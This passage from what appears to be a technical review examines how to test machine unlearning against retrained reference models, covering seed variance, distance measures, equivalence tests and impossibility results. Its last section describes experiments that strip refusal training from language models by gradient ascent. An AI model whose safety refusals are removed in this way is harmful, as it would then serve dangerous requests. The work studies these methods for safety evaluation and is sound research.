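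Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, use something closer to a reference distribution. They treat models as random draws and compare the average of a few with the average over the whole distribution. They point out that two small groups of models from the same procedure can give different answers on borderline inputs. So a developer who retrains five times has an estimate of the reference distribution, and another five runs might give a somewhat different one.

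### Stable averages and unstable answers

The most extensive public evidence on repeated training of language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). They retrained models from Pythia, an open family trained on about 300 billion tokens of English text. For each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they added nine runs to the existing one, for a total of 50. Each new run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and how documents were combined into batches.

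Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was broadly similar across seeds at each model size. On tasks where the models did better than chance, the researchers found only two runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. Both were among the largest models, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

Individual answers were much less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a four-option test where models choose each option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to only about 62.5% of the questions, even though their overall scores might be almost identical.

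This probably overstates how much the models' knowledge differs. When a model doesn't know an answer, a tiny difference in probability can decide which option it picks. In Hsu and Calmon's example, two models assign probabilities of 49% and 51% to the same answer and count as disagreeing, although they are almost equally unsure. Models with at most 410 million weights must guess often, and they did no better than chance on several of the harder tests.

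The averages also look stable in somewhat larger models. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with three billion weights three times on 21 billion tokens, using a different seed each time. The average scores over ten tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement, the scores spanned 1.6 points, but they varied much more within some categories. For words such as "any" and "ever", which English allows only in certain contexts, the three models scored 58.5, 66.1 and 66.5. Each of these scores is an average of six measurements from the second half of training, so single measurements could vary more.

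*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less reassuring results. It compared models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, across eight seeds. Their benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting weights changed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, were relatively stable, and so was the general error in predicting text. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over ten tests, which would smooth out variation on single benchmarks. A hazard score averages many questions but usually covers only one subject, so its stability may depend heavily on the subject.

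Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, also involves random choices. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large on 13 tasks, using five random seeds for each. On average, two models that differed only in their seed gave the same answer to 98% of the items in SST-2, a sentiment test, but to only 72% in RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, and 68% in COPA, a test of cause and effect. Accuracy on RTE and COPA also varied considerably between seeds.

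On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about short passages, accuracy stayed close to 85%, but pairs of models disagreed on 5.2% of the questions. Some of Zhou and colleagues' other figures can't be right as printed. They report 98.8% accuracy on a test called CB. Two models with that accuracy can disagree on at most 2.4% of the items, but the reported disagreement is 8.4%. The accuracy and disagreement figures for BoolQ and COPA are compatible.

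Seed effects can easily exceed the margin of error that researchers usually report for a benchmark, which reflects the limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives this margin as plus or minus 3.4 percentage points for a test of 1,000 items. It also reports that repeating the same fine-tuning with different seeds produced variation between runs about twice as large. For the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, the usual margin at a score of 50% would be about 2.7 points, excluding any variation from retraining.

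Averages can also hide abilities that a model either has or lacks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to add numbers did either well or badly on longer sums depending on the seed, with few in between at many model sizes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models on many tasks, where the chance of success rises with model size. Its own experiments, which used ten seeds at each of the PolyPythias sizes, link the sudden appearance of an ability to the moment when a model learns which parts of the text to draw on for that task.

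If half the retrained models scored 30% on a hazardous task and half scored 60%, the average of 45% would describe none of them. A developer who retrained only one model couldn't detect this split, and one who retrained three would miss it a quarter of the time because all three would fall in the same group. It is unknown whether scores for dangerous skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, split this way, but a developer who reports only an average can't rule it out.

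How well retraining defines the target therefore depends on what someone wants to know. The existing evidence suggests that most retrained models' average scores on a broad test agree within a few points, with occasional outliers. But two equally legitimate retrained models may well differ on whether they give the one correct detail that makes a procedure work. That difference matters more to someone worried about pathogens, and far fewer studies have measured it.

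### Rare words and hazardous facts

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoided the problem of forced choices by comparing the probabilities that models assign to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two models that assign probabilities p(s) and q(s) to each possible token s, it is

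KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s)),

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree completely. If one model gives "cold" a 90% chance and "hot" 10%, while another gives each 50%, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37.

Fehlauer and colleagues applied this to five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, using 4,662 tokens of text. At the start, the models were similar because they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. They became more alike until about step 256 of 143,000, as they learned how common each token is. They then moved sharply apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had begun. Average prediction error fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart.

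Models trained from different seeds agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more after training than before it, which is less surprising given that untrained models agree only because none of them has learned anything.

Fehlauer and colleagues did not test whether retrained models differ most on hazardous facts. The names of strains and reagents are rare nouns, which suggests that models might differ most there, but the study measured how often tokens occur, not how often a text states a fact. A dangerous instruction can consist of ordinary words, such as "dry it cold", and a rare chemical name may be made up of common tokens.

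Removing the forget set could also increase or decrease the spread among retrained models. If a few traces of a fact remain in the retain set, as in the veltrin example, the model may learn it under only some seeds. If no trace remains, all the retrained models may lack the fact and differ only in their guesses. Testing this would require training several models on the same filtered data and measuring the spread separately for common and rare subject matter.

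### What is unknown about the largest models

PolyPythias measures agreement on single answers only in models of up to 410 million weights, and the three-seed comparison at three billion weights reports only scores. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) describes ten models with the architecture of Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. Each of the ten was trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues noted that these models were not publicly available, so outsiders could not compare the models' answers.

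Leading developers train much larger models on trillions of tokens, and no study appears to have retrained one of those with several seeds. Even Yamaguchi and colleagues' three-billion-weight run took about 1,136 GPU hours, and they had enough compute to repeat only one of their configurations. A leading model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train ten more to find out how much they differ.

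Models may vary less at that scale. In Fehlauer and colleagues' experiments, the larger models became more alike in the later stages of training, and more accurate models have less room to disagree. But larger models also acquire new abilities, and an ability that a model is only just large enough to learn may appear with some seeds and not others. Developers also train their models extensively after this stage and before release, and most of the evidence on how seeds affect that further training comes from small models and narrow tasks.

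A developer could measure the spread on smaller models trained with the same procedure and extrapolate. This would probably work best for average scores, which tend to change smoothly with model size. It would work worst for a hazardous ability that the smaller models never acquire, because they would all fail and so appear not to differ.

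## Comparing an unlearned model with a set of retrained models

A developer who can retrain several times on the retain set can check an unlearned model against the results. The developer must first decide whether to measure each model's weights, the probabilities it gives to certain answers, or its score on a benchmark. The developer must also choose a distance, which expresses the difference between two sets of measurements as one number, and a tolerance, which is the largest distance they will accept. They then retrain with different seeds to sample the reference distribution, run the unlearning procedure repeatedly to sample its results, and test whether the distance between the two samples is within the tolerance.

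### What to measure

Two networks can have very different weights and behave identically, which makes it hard to test the formal definition by comparing weights, even though the definition is about distributions of models. For example, renumbering the units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights a lot without changing any output. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, add that a direct test would have to compare distributions in a space with millions or billions of dimensions.

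Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, found that comparing models by their weights can be misleading. They trained image classifiers on 100 categories, then removed five kinds of tree. They measured the distance between two models' weights and divided it by how far the reference model's weights had moved in training. When they trained from scratch, other retrained models were between 1.54 and 1.67 from the reference model on this scale. The original model, which had trained on the trees and had undergone no unlearning, was at 1.58, so this measure could not distinguish it from the retrained models.

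The scale was only slightly more useful when every model started from the same pretrained weights. In that case, retrained models were 0.72 to 0.73 from the reference, and the unmodified original was 0.75 from it.

Output probabilities separated the methods better. For models trained from scratch, Tang and colleagues report that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the retrained model on tree images was 2.9 for the best version of their method and about 5 for three established methods. Such differences may not show up in accuracy alone. With pretrained weights, another version of their method came within 0.12 points of the retrained model's accuracy on the trees but had the largest divergence of all, 7.15.

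The (ε,δ) definition also covers tests of behaviour, so a large enough difference in outputs proves that the procedure fails to meet it. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that the procedure meets the definition, because the models may differ on inputs that nobody tried.

### Choosing a distance and a tolerance

Different distances detect different failures. Suppose unlearned models score ten points below retrained models on questions about viruses and ten points above them on an equal number of questions about toxins. The difference in average score is zero, but a distance that compares scores on each question separately would reveal the problem. In an informal summary of their work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe the choice of distance as important and subtle.

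The tolerance depends on what the developer wants to claim. For a claim about safety, it could be the smallest rise in hazard score that would change the decision to release. For a claim of equivalence to retraining, the developer can divide the retrained models into two groups and measure the distance between the groups. If the tolerance is smaller than that distance, even retrained models would often fail the test. The developer should fix the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards they can always find one that the model passes.

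### Benchmarks with one retrained model

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on GPT-4-written questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each author. They then tried to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compared the results with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. Fine-tuning this reference model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, and it is a fair substitute here because the pretraining data could not have included information about invented people.

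For each question, they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(correct answer)^(1/length).

The average covers five wrong answers, P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. The correct answer is a paraphrase, since the model may have memorised the original wording. If the corrected probabilities are 0.1 for each wrong answer and 0.4 for the correct answer, the ratio is 0.25. A ratio well below 1 suggests the model knows the fact.

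Maini and colleagues then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each model, they plot the share of forget-set questions whose truth ratio is at or below each possible value. The test statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call the p-value "forget quality" and treat a high value as a sign of strong forgetting. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still describes forget quality as a measure of whether the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained one.

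The test samples questions, though, and uses only one model of each kind, so it can't measure how much retrained models differ. Retraining with another seed could give another p-value. The test also doesn't account for which question produced which ratio. If an unlearned model can answer only the first 20 questions and a retrained model only the last 20, their curves can be identical. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports that forget quality also changes considerably depending on whether the evaluator uses the paraphrased or original answers.

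Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, evaluated eight unlearning methods on language models with seven billion weights, removing news articles in one test and the Harry Potter books in another. One of their six criteria is privacy leakage, or whether an attacker can tell that the model once trained on the forget set. The attack tries to distinguish forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never saw, using how well the model predicts each one. Its success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for an attack that does no better than chance. The measure is

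privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model.

A value far below zero means the method removed too little, while a value far above zero means the method made the forget set look abnormally unfamiliar to the model, which also reveals that the set was removed. The comparison needs a retrained model because the two groups of texts may differ in style or subject, in which case even a model that saw neither would have an AUC other than 0.5.

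This comparison also uses only one retrained model. Suppose the AUC of retrained models varies between 0.48 and 0.52 depending on the seed. If a perfect unlearning procedure produced a model at 0.52, and it was compared with a retrained model at 0.48, the measured leakage would be 8.3%. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the attack's results can also vary widely with the random sample of texts.

Neither problem matters much when a method fails badly, so one retrained model can be enough to reject a method, though it is a poor basis for approving one. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested five common methods on the news articles and found leakage between −88% and −100%. Differences between random seeds are very unlikely to explain gaps that large.

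### Evaluations with many retrained models

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It attracted 1,121 teams, whose algorithms had to make an age-estimating image classifier forget roughly 2% of its training photographs. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times and compared the resulting models with 512 models retrained without those photographs, making a separate comparison for each photograph.

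For each photograph, they simulated an attacker who sees only how confident a model is in the correct age group and guesses whether the model is unlearned or retrained. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that the attacker calls retrained, and FNR the share of retrained models that the attacker calls unlearned. The estimate of ε is the larger of

ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) and ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR).

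If δ is zero, the false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20%, the two lower bounds on ε are 1.50 and 2.08, and the estimate is the larger, 2.08. The organisers tried many attacks, kept the strongest one for each photograph, and halved the points for that photograph for every additional 0.5 in ε.

This approach needs many models. Five unlearned and five retrained models can be ordered by confidence in 252 ways, counting only which kind is in each position, and in two of these a single threshold separates the kinds perfectly. So even if unlearning were exact, about 0.8% of photographs, or about eight in a forget set of 1,000, would appear to show complete failure by chance.

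The competition saved computation by starting all 512 unlearning runs from the same original model. In later experiments, the organisers compared this with a full version that used 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained models in each of 20 repetitions. The ranking of the algorithms was stable under most of the versions that used less computation. But the version with a single original model underestimated one leading entry, possibly because that algorithm added no deliberate noise and so produced less varied results.

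They also checked the simplest measure in common use, the difference in forget-set accuracy between unlearned and retrained models. Several algorithms with similar accuracy differences scored very differently under the attack-based measure.

Georgiev and colleagues developed a related measure called KLoM, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of margins. A margin is how strongly a classifier favours the correct category over the alternatives. For each input, they sort the margins of 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models into 20 bins and compute the KL divergence from the retrained group to the unlearned group. Fehlauer and colleagues did the same calculation for next tokens, using the probability of each token instead of the share of models in each bin. Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM for inputs in the forget, retain and validation sets, and report the 95th percentile as well as the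 average because a few badly handled inputs may barely change the average.

Comparing each input separately matters because retraining affects some inputs more than others. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of an ordinary sentence in Harry Potter about making telephone calls, which a model might be able to complete from other books. Unlearning should barely change how well the model predicts that sentence. Many unlearning methods raise the error on the whole forget set at once, so they raise it too much on some examples before they have raised it enough on others.

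KLoM also detects broken models. An earlier test, U-LiRA, measures whether an attacker can distinguish forget-set examples from fresh ones using an unlearned model's outputs. A model that always guesses at random passes U-LiRA because its outputs don't differ between the two groups, but it fails KLoM because retrained models don't guess at random. However, Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference distribution "somewhat arbitrary". They would accept any distribution of useful models that does not depend on the forget set, including models from a different training algorithm. A report of a KLoM score therefore needs to describe how the reference models were trained.

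| Evaluation | What it compares | Retrained models | Unlearned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Truth ratios on forget-set questions | 1 | 1 |
| MUSE, privacy leakage | Success of an attack that looks for signs of training | 1 | 1 |
| NeurIPS competition | Confidence on each forget-set photograph | 512 | 512, from one original model |
| KLoM | Margin on each input | 100 | 100 |

Both evaluations with many models used small image classifiers. Maini and colleagues considered the competition's approach but decided that training more than 500 copies of a language model was not feasible.

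### Failing to find a difference

A high p-value can mean that two models are alike, or that the evaluator had too little data to tell them apart. TOFU illustrates this because its forget sets differ in size. Suppose the largest gap between the two curves is 0.2. With 2 authors and 40 questions, the p-value is about 0.40, which looks like good forgetting. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.0000002.

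The ordinary test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that. For a claim of removal, this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a developer can pass by collecting less data. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the developer has to collect enough data to rule that out. The developer usually does this by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that all of it lies within the tolerance on both sides. The interval is 90% because each side is a separate test with a 5% error rate.

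Suppose unlearned models score 1 point higher on average than retrained models, both groups have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tolerance is 3 points.

| Models in each group | 90% interval for the difference | Ordinary test (5% level) | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Finds no difference | Does not show equivalence |
| 20 | −0.1 to 2.1 | Finds no difference | Shows equivalence |
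| 100 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Finds a difference | Shows equivalence |

With five models, neither test is conclusive. With 100, the developer can conclude that unlearned models score higher, but by too little to matter under the chosen standard. A developer concerned only about hazard can drop the lower limit and check only the upper end of the interval.

Two groups of models can have equivalent averages but different shares of dangerous models. A small sample gives little information about rare outcomes. If none of five retrained models scores above 40% on WMDP, the true share of such models could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. If none of 512 does, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

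### Starting from more than one original model

An unlearned model depends on the random choices in both its original training and the unlearning. Researchers often repeat only the unlearning, because that takes less compute. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (2025, revised 2026), Lanyon, Finke and colleagues measured the variation this misses. They trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds, applied each unlearning method ten times to each classifier, and repeated this for 15 combinations of dataset and removed category.

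For most methods Lanyon and colleagues tested, the original training seed caused more variation than the unlearning seed. The extreme case was a corrected version of a method called SSD, which is deterministic, so repeating it on the same model produces no variation. But when they removed whole categories, its accuracy on the removed category had an average variance of 455 across training seeds, or a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The unlearning seed mattered more in some cases, such as when they removed a subcategory with a method that assigns random labels. The variance there was 43 across unlearning seeds and 7 across training seeds.

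Let I be the number of original models and J the number of unlearning runs from each. Write T for the variance due to training and V for the variance due to unlearning. The variance of the overall average is

(T + V/J) / I.

Suppose T is 9 and V is 4. Ten unlearning runs from one original model give a variance of 9 + 4/10, or 9.4, and adding more runs from that model cannot bring it below 9. Ten runs split evenly across five original models give a variance of (9 + 4/2) / 5, or 2.2.

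Training usually takes much more compute than unlearning, so the best design may still include several unlearning runs per model. For a fixed compute budget, Lanyon and colleagues derive the best number of runs per model, J, as the square root of (V/T) × (training compute / unlearning compute), rounded up. If training takes 100 times as much compute as unlearning in this example, J is 7. The number of original models needed can also be very large. Estimating accuracy on the removed category to within one point either way for the unlearning method UNSIR required 184 training seeds on average, with three unlearning runs each.

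Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small test on a language model with one billion weights, using five training seeds and TOFU's two-author forget set. For some methods, the results covered almost the entire possible range. This test is weaker evidence than the image experiments because they ran unlearning only once per model, so they could not separate variation between training seeds from variation between unlearning runs. It is also weaker because p-values from 40 questions can vary widely even when nothing important has changed.

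These results matter most for claims about a method. A developer with one original model to repair does not need to know how the method would have worked on other models, but cannot rely on a published average either. If T is 9, the method's typical result on this model could easily be three points better or worse than the average over all models.

### Judging one model against five

The developer will release a single unlearned model, and may have only a few retrained models to compare it with. Suppose five retrained models have hazard scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the score of one further retrained model 95% of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, it extends either side of the mean by

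2.776 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 6.1 points.

The multiplier is 2.776 instead of the usual 1.96 because five models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The term under the square root accounts for both the uncertainty in the mean and the variation of the new model.

If the mean is 30%, the interval runs from 23.9% to 36.1%. An unlearned model that scores 35% would look like an ordinary retrained model, even if five of those percentage points came from hazardous knowledge that the method failed to remove. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, 6.1 points is about 77 questions.

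Retraining more models narrows the interval, from 9.9 points either side with three models to 4.3 with 20. It can never shrink below about 3.9 points either side, because the remaining width reflects real variation among retrained models. One retrained model is not enough to estimate the interval, and the formula is wrong if scores divide into a high and a low group.

A narrower measurement may help more than extra retrained models. Suppose 40 of the biology questions concern one laboratory procedure, all five retrained models score between 20% and 30% on them, and the unlearned model scores 60%. That difference is clear, even though it adds only about one point to the total score. The developer has to choose the 40 questions in advance, because in a large benchmark some group of questions will look unusual by chance.

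### When retraining is unaffordable

Even one retraining run may be too expensive for a leading language model. Triantafillou and colleagues note that an evaluation that takes more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. They suggest evaluating a method thoroughly once and then using it many times to spread out the computation, provided its performance does not change unexpectedly with new forget sets.

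That condition can fail. Tang and colleagues' method closely matched retraining when they used it to remove whole categories of images, but it had almost no effect when they used it on 2,500 images chosen at random. In models trained from scratch, accuracy on those images stayed at 97% or higher, compared with 75% for a retrained model. They also report a diagnostic that can flag this problem before unlearning begins.

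Some researchers guess the reference score instead. For the cybersecurity questions in WMDP, Tang and Khanna assume that a retrained model would score 25%, the same as random guessing, and measure how far unlearning has moved the original model's score towards that figure. If the original model scores 43% and the unlearned model scores 34%, the method has covered half the distance. But if retrained models would average 34%, the method has covered the full distance. Their measure also counts any score below the reference as complete success, so it cannot detect when a method lowers the score too far.

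Another option is to retrain only the last stage. Lanyon and colleagues needed only about ten minutes to train each language model in their test, because they fine-tuned a finished model instead of starting from random weights. Retraining the last stage gives a true reference when the forget set entered during fine-tuning, as the fictitious author profiles in TOFU did. Most hazardous knowledge probably enters earlier, from papers and textbooks scattered through the pretraining data. A developer could fine-tune a model on invented hazards and practise removing them, but success would not show that the same method can remove knowledge the model acquired gradually from thousands of sources.

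A developer can avoid that problem by training many small models from scratch, with and without the forget set, and running the full comparison on them. This can expose a method that doesn't work, but a method that succeeds on small models may still fail on a large one. Small models lack some hazardous abilities. Lanyon and colleagues also found large differences between original models with the same architecture and data, so there is little reason to expect a model a thousand times larger to respond in the same way.

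Researchers may also be able to predict what a retrained model would do. Georgiev and colleagues use data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's output on a given input. In one version, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a weight to each example. They then add up the weights of the examples in the retain set to predict the retrained model's output. Georgiev and colleagues adjusted image classifiers to match such predictions, and this worked nearly as well as matching the outputs of real retrained models.

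They could establish that only because they had real retrained models for the final comparison. A developer without retrained models would have to use the same predictions to guide the unlearning and to check it, so any mistake in the predictions would go unnoticed. Fitting the predictions can also require training many models, which only makes sense if those models are much smaller or if the developer can reuse the results for many removal requests.

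## Checking whether the target can be reached from the model at hand

The reference distribution can exist even if a developer cannot reach it by adjusting the original model. A retain set and a training procedure are enough to define it, even if nobody ever retrains. But the trained model and the forget set may not contain enough information to determine it.

The same difficulty arises with much simpler records. Suppose a teacher has kept only the average mark of a class, 60, and must exclude one pupil's mark of 80. The new average is 55 if the class had five pupils and 59 if it had 21. There is a right answer either way, but the teacher can't calculate it without knowing the class size.

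### Different data, same model

In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that even the best unlearning algorithm can run into this problem. They study forget-only unlearning, in which the algorithm receives the trained model and the forget set, but no retained data, checkpoints or other records from training.

Their simplest example is a learner that places a threshold at the leftmost positive example on a line and labels everything at or beyond it positive. If one dataset has positive examples at 3 and 5, and another has them at 3 and 9, the learner returns a threshold of 3 for both. If someone then asks to delete the example at 3, retraining without it would give a threshold of 5 for the first dataset and 9 for the second.

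A forget-only algorithm receives the same two inputs in both cases, a threshold of 3 and a request to delete 3, so it must respond in the same way. If it returns 5, it is right about the first dataset and off by 4 on the second. If it returns 7, it is off by 2 on both. More computation can't help, because the difference between the datasets vanished during training. (Forging is a different matter, since there someone produces a training record that credits the weights to data that played no part.)

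Adding noise to the output could hide the difference between 5 and 9, but a threshold with that much noise would be of little use. An algorithm that ignored its inputs altogether, and always drew from the same distribution, would match retraining perfectly by this standard. Radić and colleagues therefore also require that an algorithm asked to delete nothing should return a model close to the one it received. Let u be the largest probability with which it may move a model by more than r, where r is less than half the gap between the retraining targets. If N datasets give the same trained model but have targets separated by at least that gap, then

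ε ≥ max{ ln N + (1/γ) ln(1 − u), (1/γ) ln((N − 1)/N) − ln u }.

Here ε limits the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. The constant γ depends on which member of the family the developer uses. When γ approaches 1, ε becomes the same as in the (ε,δ) definition with δ = 0.

With two datasets, u = 0.01 and γ = 1, the bound is about 3.9, and e^ε is 50. The unlearned threshold can't be close to both 5 and 9, so it is close to one of them, say 5, at most half the time. It is therefore far from 5 at least 50% of the time, while a model retrained on the first dataset, with the permitted noise, is far from 5 only 1% of the time, which gives a ratio of at least 50. With 1,000 datasets, the ratio rises to 990. An ε of 0.5 allows a ratio of only 1.65.

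The result is stronger for support vector machines, which separate two kinds of example with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Radić and colleagues construct two datasets that share one example and produce the same model. In one version, both datasets give the weights (10, 0). Retraining without the shared example gives (5, 5) for one dataset and (5, −5) for the other. Moving the examples closer to the origin increases the distance between the two retrained models without limit. So no forget-only algorithm with a fixed amount of noise can guarantee a finite ε for every dataset, even when deleting a single example.

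Much of that distance comes from the length of the weight vectors, which doesn't affect classification. If the learner returns only the direction of the vector, the distance in this example stays at √2 and the bound is finite. But the two retrained boundaries are still at right angles, so they would disagree on half of all inputs if the inputs were spread evenly in every direction.

Radić and colleagues also prove that such collisions exist for a broad class of learners that minimise training errors, but their proof works by deleting almost the whole dataset. If ten examples are enough to identify any model in the class, the construction deletes up to 110 examples and keeps at most ten. This is very different from the case of a developer who removes a thousandth of a corpus.

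### What the model would have to store

An algorithm could avoid these collisions if training left more information in the model. Radić and colleagues calculate how much the threshold learner would need. They consider n examples on a line with N positions, each example lying somewhere in its own stretch of N/n positions. The ordinary learner stores one of these locations, which takes log(N/n) bits. To support deletions of up to m examples, where n is at least 2m, the information I(M; S) that the model M holds about the dataset S must satisfy

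I(M; S) ≥ m [ log(N/n) − β log(N/n − 1) − h(β) ].

Here β is an upper bound on the probability that the algorithm returns the wrong threshold, and h(β) = −β log β − (1 − β) log(1 − β) is a further allowance for error. The factor m appears because different requests make different examples the new boundary. The developer doesn't know in advance which request will arrive, so the model must store the answers to all of them.

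Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each in a stretch of 1,024 positions. The ordinary model holds 10 bits. Supporting any deletion of up to 100 examples takes at least 1,000 bits if the algorithm must always be right, and about 850 if it may be wrong 10% of the time. A single threshold can't store that many bits, so the learner would have to output more than a threshold.

In another example, the ordinary model holds no information about the data. Linear regression, with a standard penalty of strength 1 on large coefficients, fits one coefficient to a category that has one, two or three positive labels and the same number of negative ones. The labels cancel, so the coefficient is always 0. After one positive label is deleted, the coefficient should become −1/2, −1/4 or −1/6, depending on how many labels there were, and that number can't be recovered from the 0.

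These are worst-case results about guarantees that must hold for every dataset and request, whereas a developer has one dataset and perhaps one request. Language models have billions of weights and can reproduce some training text word for word, so they may already hold much of the necessary information. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearning algorithm could use it, and they have not calculated their bounds for modern architectures. They stress that forget-only unlearning can succeed when the model and the forget set determine the target. Unlearning began as a way to protect privacy, but a model that stored extra information about its training data to make unlearning possible might also reveal more of that data.

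### Same data, different order

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) considers the reverse case, where the same data produce different models. Developers train language models in stages, starting with general text and moving to narrower data, such as instructions, refusals of harmful requests and worked math problems. Changing the order of the stages changes the final weights.

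Yu and colleagues call their standard retrain equivalence. For an unlearned model U, a retrained model R and test inputs x₁ to x_m, they define the distance

d(U, R) = (1/m) Σ ‖U(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ)‖²,

where U(xᵢ) and R(xᵢ) are the two models' predictions. Retrain equivalence holds if d is no larger than a chosen tolerance. Unlike the (ε,δ) definition, this compares two individual models, so it ignores the spread among retrained models.

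They ask whether local unlearning, which uses only the trained model and gradients on the forget set, can meet this standard. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the error fastest. The simplest local method, gradient ascent, repeatedly takes a small step in that direction, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set. Local methods are popular because the amount of computation depends on the size of the forget set, not that of the whole corpus.

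Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another on B and then on A, with each stage penalised for moving far from the weights it started with. Both models then undergo the same gradient ascent on the same k forget examples. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights beforehand, the difference after t steps is

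Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

The matrix X contains the inputs of the forget examples, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The labels drop out because they push both models equally. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget examples and leaves the rest alone. Yu and colleagues show that this part is almost never zero to begin with, so after some number of steps

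d ≥ c (1 + ρ)²ᵗ

for positive constants c and ρ. Once d exceeds four times the tolerance, the two models can't both be within the tolerance of a single retrained model. The factor is four because d is a squared distance.

A model with a single weight shows how fast this happens. Suppose the correct answer on a forget example is 1, and the model predicts 1.10 after one order of training and 1.11 after the other. With a step size of 0.05, each step of gradient ascent moves a prediction 10% further from the correct answer.

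| Steps | First model | Second model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 12.74 | 13.91 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1,379 | 1,517 | 18,990 |

By step 50, neither prediction resembles what any retrained model would give. The exponential divergence therefore comes partly from running an unstable method for too long, which would ruin the model even if there were only one possible order of training. If a retrained model would predict 1.26, the first model gets there after ten steps and the second after nine, so the developer's problem in this example is knowing when to stop.

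When the model has many weights, a better stopping rule isn't enough. Gradient ascent on a linear model never changes the weights in directions that don't affect its predictions on the forget examples. If the two orders of training left the models different in those directions, they stay different however many steps the developer takes on either model.

Gradient ascent can also miss the target when there is only one training history. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, attribute this to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets, which means that damaging predictions on one also damages them on the other. In logistic regression, a simple classification method, they found that unlearning could leave a model further from the retrained one than it was before.

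### The experiments on language models

Yu and colleagues then tested whether order matters within the few steps that developers use in practice. They took five Llama and Qwen base models, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights, and gave each one four stages of further training. Three stages taught instruction following, facts about TOFU's fictitious authors and school mathematics, always in that order. The remaining stage taught the model to refuse unsafe requests, and it came first, second, third or last. They then tried to remove the refusal training with gradient ascent and two gentler variants, NPO and SimNPO, which produced 60 unlearned models.

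They chose refusals because refusal training is a realistic stage, although removing it makes a model more dangerous. Their forget score is the fall in the average log-probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores after one pass of gradient ascent through the forget set:

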